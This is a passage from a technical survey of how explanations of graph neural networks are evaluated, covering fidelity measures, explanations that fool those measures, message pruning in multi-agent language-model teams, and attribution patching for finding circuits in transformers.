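Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiments on images, time series and text rather than graphs. They added increasing amounts of noise to explanations and checked whether each measure ranked the noisier ones lower, with a correlation of −1 meaning a perfect ranking. For Grad-CAM explanations on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the correlation was 0.81 for ordinary deletion fidelity, 0.99 for retraining, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. With another explainer on the same images, Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity both reached −1.00. On text, ordinary deletion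 fidelity did nearly as well as the other measures, apparently because missing words had little effect on the models. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first checking how fast a model's accuracy falls under random masking, and using ordinary deletion fidelity if it hardly falls.

The copy still differs from the original network. Fine-tuning on random masks trains it to use b when a is missing, so it may come to rely on evidence that the original ignored. Comparing the two networks' predictions on intact inputs doesn't rule this out, because they can make the same predictions from different evidence. Removing random edges during the original training would avoid the problem, because researchers could then explain and test the same network, but only the network's developer can train it this way.

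### Measures that disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write the common measures in one general form:

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\left[d(f(G), f(G'))\right], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\left[d(f(G), f(G'))\right]$$

Here $R$ is the explanation, $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, $p_R$ generates altered graphs that keep the explanation, and $p_C$ generates altered graphs that keep everything else. Choices of $p_R$ include deleting all the other edges, deleting a few of them at random, and replacing them with part of another graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing $p_R$ can move an explanation from one end of the scale to the other.

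In an experiment on an artificial dataset called Motif2, explanations from the network LECI scored higher than those from the network GSAT under one choice (81 to 78) but lower under another (82 to 84). These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

A second proof shows that deletion scores can fail to penalize an explanation for including useless edges. Suppose a one-layer network classifies a node at the end of a long chain, so only the edge attached to that node can affect the prediction. One explanation contains only that edge, and another contains the whole chain. Deleting either explanation removes the same message, so ordinary deletion fidelity gives both the same score. Robust Fidelity does too, because the useful edge has the same chance of being removed no matter how many useless edges the explanation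 includes.

Azzolin and colleagues' solution is to delete a fixed number of edges from every explanation. Deleting one edge removes the useful edge half the time from a two-edge explanation but only a tenth of the time from a ten-edge one, so padding an explanation with irrelevant edges lowers its score. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of the graph to the top 90%, the new measure fell from 54 to 34, while Robust Fidelity rose from 18 to 21.

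The fixed number should depend on the average graph size in the dataset, not on the size of each graph. If it were 10% of each graph's edges, the same two-edge explanation would lose one edge in a graph with 10 edges and both in a graph with 20. F-Fidelity's cap is a share of each input's size, which is harmless for images of equal size but could distort comparisons between molecules of different sizes.

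Perfect scores are not always desirable either. In some networks, any change to the computation graph changes the output, so a perfectly faithful explanation has to include the entire graph and is therefore uninformative.

### Useless explanations that pass the tests

One way to test a measure is to give it explanations that are certainly wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) construct such explanations in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, using self-explainable networks. In these networks, an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone.

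In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier maps green to 0 and violet to 1. The network is always right, but its explanations contain only irrelevant nodes. L2X similarly encoded digits in the position of a single pixel. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several self-explainable designs can reach the lowest possible error this way if every graph contains a suitable node for each class.

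They also deliberately trained networks to give irrelevant explanations, by adding a second loss that rewards the extractor for selecting a chosen irrelevant node. On sentences labelled by sentiment, a GSAT network trained this way gave a comma or a full stop as its explanation and was still 82.6% accurate, compared with 84.0% after normal training. Such explanations can also arise without any manipulation.

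The table gives the percentage of GSAT's useless explanations that each measure rejected. MNISTsp consists of handwritten digits converted to graphs.

| Dataset | Sufficiency gap | Deletion fidelity | Robust sufficiency gap | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| MNISTsp | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
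| Sentences | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

The red and blue graphs show why a removal test can fail. If the explanation is the green node, the usual sufficiency test deletes everything else. With no red or blue nodes left, blue nodes don't outnumber red ones, so the prediction is still 0 and the green node appears sufficient. Deleting only enough red nodes to put blue in the majority would change the prediction and show that the explanation is false.

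Azzolin and colleagues propose a new measure, EST, which also tests sufficiency but allows every kind of change to the rest of the graph instead of just one. It was the most consistent of the measures, but it still missed about half of the useless explanations on the red and blue graphs.

Gem avoids this kind of private code because its target network is frozen. But Gem and its competitors are usually evaluated with the same measures that failed to detect these explanations, so a good score on any one measure is weak evidence for an explainer.

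### Networks that don't use the planted motif

Comparing an explanation with a planted motif avoids distribution shift but assumes that the network relies on the motif. A network can instead reach high accuracy through a spurious correlation, as Zhang, Betala and Agarwal note in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), citing Faber and colleagues' *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021).

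*GNNInterpreter* (2022), for example, generates graphs that a network strongly associates with a class. For a class defined by a motif called House-X, the generated graphs didn't match the motif. A follow-up experiment replaced House-X with misleading patterns, and the network still assigned a large portion of those graphs to the House-X class. It had apparently learned only part of the motif.

When the network uses only part of a motif, the motif test gives the better explanation a lower score. A house has six edges, three of which form the triangle at the top. If the network recognises houses by the triangle alone, a faithful explainer gives those three edges high scores and all other edges the same low score, which results in an AUC of 0.75. An explainer that highlights the entire house gets 1.00, although the network doesn't use half of the highlighted edges.

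Dataset design can reduce both problems. In Zhang and colleagues' TRIANGLE dataset, half the graphs contain triangles, and the other half (the negative graphs) are similar but have one edge missing from every triangle. The negative graphs still contain the other two edges, so the network can't succeed by recognising only part of the pattern. Deleting a triangle edge from a graph with one triangle also produces a graph very similar to the negative graphs in the training data, which makes a rise in loss easier to interpret.

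### Scoring explanations by how well they generalise

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a known motif for each new dataset. If an explainer has found the real cause of a label, they argue, a network that concentrates on that cause should do better on unfamiliar kinds of graphs. They extract the most common connected pattern from an explainer's output, mark every node that matches it, and train a new network with a penalty for responding to the unmarked nodes. The Explanation Generalization Score is the percentage improvement over a network without this guidance:

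$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Both performances are balanced accuracies on graphs unlike the training data, such as heavier molecules. A rise from 0.60 to 0.66 gives a score of 10%.

With the correct nodes as guidance, the score was positive in all 32 main comparisons for GAT networks, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each figure is the best result from three test sets. If the guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the best of them would be positive seven times in eight, so one positive score is weak evidence that the guidance helped. Even so, 32 out of 32 would be unlikely by chance. With GINs, correct guidance made performance worse in two of the comparisons on molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups.

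The test did not distinguish well between actual explainers. On TRIANGLE, many of the eight explainers scored exactly zero. Their most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which matches almost any part of a graph. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty applied to nothing and training was the same as without guidance.

Even a reliable score of this kind would not measure what Gem tries to explain. An explainer that correctly reported a network's reliance on a spurious pattern would score low, while one that ignored the network and highlighted the real cause would score high. The score is therefore more useful to scientists looking for causes in the data than to developers trying to find out what their network has learned.

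## The same training method applied to language models

Gem's training method needs only a graph, a way to remove its edges and a measure of how much worse the output gets without them, so it isn't limited to graph neural networks. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applies it to teams of language models that exchange messages. Its method, E2-Explainer, blocks one message at a time, measures how much worse the team does, and trains an explainer to predict which messages the team needs.

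Each agent in such a team is a language model with a role, such as Mathematical Analyst or Inspector. An edge from one agent to another means that the second reads the first one's reply before writing its own. A final agent reads all the replies and gives the team's answer. A separate program, the topology generator, chooses the edges for each question. Messages lengthen the prompts, and providers charge by the token (a piece of text about the length of a short word), so a user may want to cut the messages that make no difference to the answer.

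### Scoring a message

Let $Q(G)$ be the team's task score on a question with communication graph $G$, such as the share of runs in which its answer is correct. E2-Explainer runs the team five times on the intact graph and five times with edge $e$ blocked, then calculates

$$u_e^{\text{task}} = \max\left(0,\ Q(G) - Q(G \setminus e)\right)$$

This is the counterpart of Gem's loss increase, except that it clips negative values to zero.

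Five right-or-wrong results allow only six possible values of $Q$, so many edges tie. To separate them, Li and colleagues add semantic entropy, which measures how much the team's answers differ in meaning. They group answers that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy of the groups' shares, which is 0 if all five answers agree and $\ln 5$, or 1.61, if they all differ. The second signal, $u_e^{\text{sem}}$, is the rise in entropy after blocking the edge, again with negative values set to zero. The combined score is

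$$u_e = 0.8\,u_e^{\text{task}} + 0.2\,\frac{u_e^{\text{sem}}}{\ln 5}$$

Suppose the correct answer is 49. The intact team answers 49 four times and 84 once, which gives a task score of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.50. With one message blocked, it answers 49 twice, 84 twice and 35 once, for a task score of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.05. The message's combined score is then 0.39.

Entropy doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can reward the wrong messages. If the intact team gives the same wrong answer five times, and blocking a message leads to the right answer in three of five runs, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.67. The message gets a combined score of 0.08 even though it was keeping the team from the right answer.

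### From scores to a smaller team

Li and colleagues rank the edges by score, keep a set share of them, and turn the result into a graph that the team of agents can run. This last step always keeps the final agent, drops the agents whose remaining edges score lowest, and never adds an edge. The default setting removes 25% of the edges and 20% of the agents, rounded up. Dropping an agent also removes all its messages, so the method can remove many more edges than the 25%. In the four cases the paper describes in detail, pruning reduced six possible connections to two.

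Gem's distillation retests each edge after the earlier deletions, whereas E2-Explainer ranks the edges only once, so if two agents pass on the same fact, both messages can score zero and be removed. Li and colleagues don't test combinations of edges because the number of combinations grows too fast. They rely on the accuracy of the finished team as a check.

The explainer consists of small perceptrons. Its inputs are the question, each agent's role and position in the graph, and the desired size of the explanation. It predicts the probability that each edge and each agent belongs to the extracted subgraph. Like PGExplainer and unlike Gem's explainer, it can give the two directions of a connection different scores. Each of the six benchmarks has its own explainer, trained on 40 questions. Once trained, an explainer doesn't need correct answers or trial runs of the team.

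### When the system is random

Unlike a frozen graph neural network, a team of language models can give different answers even if its graph stays the same, because the models usually sample each token from a probability distribution. Li and colleagues use a low temperature of 0.2, which makes the sampling less random but not deterministic.

The problem appears in one of their own cases, where the agents had to work out how many apps Dave deleted from his phone. He started with 59 files and 15 apps, and had 30 files and 12 apps left after deleting some of each. The intact team answered 47, while the team without its Programming Expert correctly answered 3. But the Mathematical Analyst, which received only the question in both runs, also changed its answer from 47 to 3. Its input was identical, so removing the other agent can't explain that change. Li and colleagues also caution against attributing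 the correction to the removal.

Five runs are too few to average out this noise. Suppose the team is right 80% of the time with or without a particular message. The intact team will still do better than the altered one in 34% of such tests. The differences average zero before clipping, but setting the negative ones to zero raises the average to 0.095, so the useless message looks slightly helpful. Covert and colleagues found that an explainer can learn through random noise but not through systematic error, and clipping turns some of the random noise into systematic error. It distorts the ranking less than the scores, because all the useless messages in a graph gain by similar amounts. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take 128 runs of each version.

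The causal interpretation also becomes weaker. Blocking a message is still an experiment, but comparing runs with and without the message now estimates only its average effect, as in a medical trial, rather than its effect on a single answer.

Unlike cross-entropy, a task score needs only the team's final text, so it works even when a provider hides the model's probabilities. However, it is much less sensitive. A fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.88 shows up in the loss after a single run, while five right-or-wrong results would almost never reveal it. No message can have a positive task score if the team always fails the question, or if it always succeeds whichever single message is removed. The second case is probably common, since teams built by the generator G-Designer correctly answer 98% of the questions in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. In both cases,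 the ranking depends on entropy or, if that doesn't change either, on how the program breaks ties.

### Accuracy, cost and transfer

The tests covered four sets of mathematical word problems, the multiple-choice test MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. Every agent was a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The explainers learned only from G-Designer's graphs and then reduced graphs from four generators. The last column below shows the change in accuracy, recalculated so that every question counts equally.

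| Generator | Average accuracy, intact | Average accuracy, reduced | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARG-Designer | 88.00 | 88.44 | −20.1% | −0.46 |
| OFA-MAS | 89.41 | 89.94 | −25.6% | −0.43 |
| AgentPrune | 89.51 | 90.09 | −24.9% | +0.46 |
| G-Designer | 89.63 | 90.71 | −25.1% | +0.50 |

Token use fell in all 24 combinations of generator and benchmark, by between 10.6% and 44.0%. The gains in accuracy are doubtful. The published averages give HumanEval's 124 problems the same weight as the 1,319 in GSM8K, and when every question counts equally, two of the four generators lose accuracy. G-Designer's gain of 2.29 points on HumanEval amounts to solving about three more problems.

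Most of the savings come from removing agents rather than edges, as the results for G-Designer's graphs show:

| Edges removed | Agents removed | Change in average accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | +0.42 | −1.7% |
| 50% | none | +0.15 | −2.2% |
| 75% | none | +0.51 | −5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | +1.09 | −25.1% |
| 50% | 20% | −0.62 | −23.3% |
| 25% | 40% | −0.91 | −42.6% |

Removing three quarters of the edges barely changed the accuracy, so the messages can't have mattered much on these benchmarks. Every agent receives the question, and the final agent reads every reply whether or not the agents exchanged messages. A single model that samples several answers and takes the most common one averaged 88.8%, compared with 89.6% for G-Designer's intact teams. The choice of edges still mattered somewhat, because most random deletions lowered accuracy on MMLU and HumanEval.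 But the tables don't include teams that lost random agents, which would be the fairest comparison for the default setting.

Another experiment trained explainers on the task score alone, the signal closest to Gem's. The reduced teams scored 77.8% on MMLU and 87.5% on HumanEval, slightly below the intact teams' 78.7% and 88.4%. Adding entropy to the training signal raised the scores to 79.7% and 90.7%. These differences are between one and four questions.

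The explainers also worked on graphs unlike those in their training data. Pruning six-agent graphs with explainers trained on five-agent graphs cut token use by 10% on MMLU and 19% on HumanEval, and accuracy rose slightly on both. On hand-made graphs such as chains and stars, token use fell in all 30 combinations and accuracy held or rose in 25 (the paper's text says 26). Training on graphs from the same source still helped. On AgentPrune's graphs, an explainer trained on AgentPrune scored 90.1% on HumanEval, compared with 88.2% for one trained on G-Designer. Because each benchmark has its own explainer, these experiments don't test transfer to new kinds of question.

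The token counts leave out the many tokens used to train the explainer. On MultiArith, an intact G-Designer team uses about 5,100 tokens per question, and the reduced team uses about 1,430 fewer. If each graph has three messages, as in the paper's MultiArith case, scoring the 40 training graphs takes 1,200 runs, or about 6.1 million tokens. It would take roughly 4,300 questions to save that many tokens, and the test set has 600.

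### Estimating every edge from one gradient

The same problem arises inside a single language model, with the edges between a transformer's components (its component graph, as distinct from the computation graph of an input). The noising test described earlier is a form of activation patching, and its result for one edge is

$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}(x;\ z_e \leftarrow z'_e) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

where $z_e$ and $z'_e$ are the values that the edge carries on the normal input $x$ and on the corrupted one. The test takes one run per edge, and the component graph of GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

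Gem avoids these runs on new inputs by training an explainer. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), avoids them with a gradient:

$$\text{EAP}(e) = (z'_e - z_e)^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_e}$$

If an edge's value changes from 2 to 5 and the gradient of the loss is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs, and it requires no training. Unlike Gem, it requires access to the model's internal values and gradients.

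The estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, z-3)$, and $z$ again changes from 2 to 5. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at $z=2$ is zero, so EAP's estimate is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this weakness and the usual remedy, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the change and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 2. Using $m$ points takes $m$ times as much computation.

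Curvature also causes large errors in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared EAP's estimates with measured effects and found that the correlation was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$) and the estimates were about twice as large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

### Attribution patching in graph neural networks

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to graph neural networks. It scores the connections between a network's neurons, not the edges of its input graph, so the result describes how the network computes rather than which bonds mattered in one molecule. A graph neural network uses the same neurons at every node, so each connection gets many scores, which *MINAR* averages over the nodes and then over many graphs. The corrupted inputs keep the original nodes and edges and change only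 the features, so that every value has a counterpart in the original input. To build a circuit, *MINAR* takes the highest-scoring connections one by one and adds the best complete path from input to output through each.

MINAR was first tested on a two-layer network trained to find shortest paths. Earlier theory predicted that the network would implement the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for this task, with ten parameters. MINAR found exactly this circuit among 18,240 connections. On its own, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, against 0.0578 for the full network, and removing it raised the error to about 21,900. This was an easy case because training had pushed most weights towards zero, and ranking connections by the size of their weights also found the circuit.

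A second network learned to predict both shortest distances and whether a node is reachable from the source. It was 100% accurate on reachability, but the circuit showed that it reused its distance estimate instead of computing reachability separately. It multiplied the estimate by a negative number and added a constant, so large distances counted as unreachable. Test accuracy couldn't have revealed this shortcut. In a larger network trained on seven algorithms, a simpler score, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, often matched or beat both EAP and EAP-IG.

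### Training a graph network to find circuits

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train a graph neural network to find the circuit in a transformer's component graph. Their reason for using a graph network is that edges interact. If two edges enter the same component and patching changes their messages by small amounts $d_1$ and $d_2$, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by about

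$$d_1^\top Q\, d_2$$

where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the component's input. EAP uses only first derivatives and leaves this term out. A graph network can pass information between related edges before scoring them.

The experiment used small transformers trained to carry out known programs, so their correct circuits are known. Graph Circuit Learning, the main method, was trained on 25 of these transformers and then scored the edges of 16 others. A control version had the same inputs but no message passing. Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, which trains a small network to produce edge masks. Their version replaces masked messages with corrupted ones and learns to preserve the transformer's output.

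On the 16 held-out cases, the median AUC for identifying the circuit's edges was 0.946 for Graph Circuit Learning, 0.926 for the same method without message passing and 0.950 for PGExplainer. EAP-IG, which requires no training, had the highest median. An earlier round with a different selection of cases gave 0.902, 0.825 and 0.858 for the three trained methods, so it isn't clear whether Graph Circuit Learning or PGExplainer performs better.

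These AUCs came from circuits of ten fixed sizes. The ranking changes when every score can serve as a cut-off, or when the circuit can have no more edges than the correct one:

| Method | Source of the scores | Median AUC, all cut-offs | Median precision at the correct size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Circuit Learning | known circuits of other transformers | 0.945 | 0.534 |
| The same, no message passing | known circuits of other transformers | 0.858 | 0.381 |
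| PGExplainer, adapted | outputs under fitted masks | 0.887 | 0.500 |
| ACDC | measured effects of removals | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| EAP-IG | averaged gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 |
| EAP | gradients | 0.960 | 0.600 |

Message passing helped on every measure, though its lead of 0.020 on the main measure is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. The trained network had no advantage over the simpler methods. EAP identified the correct edges more precisely, even though the network's inputs include the messages and gradients from which EAP calculates its scores. ACDC, which tests removals one after another, did best in both columns. The median correct circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges, so a method can have a high AUC and a precision of about one half.

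None of these methods learns the way Gem does. Graph Circuit Learning needs correct circuits to learn from, and there is no established way to obtain them for ordinary language models. The adapted PGExplainer can be fitted without them, but it learns from many simultaneous replacements rather than single removals, and it must be refitted for every transformer and task. ACDC measures the effects of removals but involves no training.

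*MechRL* (2026) comes closer. It uses reinforcement learning to train a network to remove edges from GPT-2 small's component graph, rewarding it for preserving the model's output under patching. After training on twelve tasks, the same network found a faithful circuit for a new one. Like RC-Explainer for graph neural networks, it learns from the effects of removals and can reuse what it learned.

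### Predicting the effect of removing part of a prompt

A language model can also learn to predict in words how removing part of an input changes a model's output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a random hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They ran the target model with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed, and to what. An explainer model then learned to predict both from the question. In a second task, it learned to predict the outcome of activation patching on factual sentences, such as replacing activations from "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of".

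The target was Qwen3-8B in both tasks. An exact match requires the explainer to predict correctly whether the answer changes and what it becomes.

| Explainer | Hint removed, exact match | Hint removed, answer correct | Patching, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 90.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 71.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 35.3 | 5.0 |

Training made a large difference. The untrained model predicted that the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the hint changed it in about half. Li and colleagues attribute the trained Qwen's lead over Llama to privileged access, a model's ability to use its own internal workings to explain itself. The lead on the hint task may have a simpler explanation. Predicting Qwen's answer without the hint mostly requires answering the question as Qwen would, which a copy of Qwen can do without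 any insight into how it reaches its answers. The lead is smaller for patching, where this shortcut is less useful.

The training method is close to Gem's, but it loses most of the speed that is the main reason for using it. Gem's explainer replaces dozens of runs of the target network with one fast pass. Here the explainer is as large as the target, so predicting the effect of removing one hint takes about as much computation as removing it and running the target again. Li and colleagues advise checking such predictions against real interventions when the stakes are high, and for a single hint that check takes only one or two runs.
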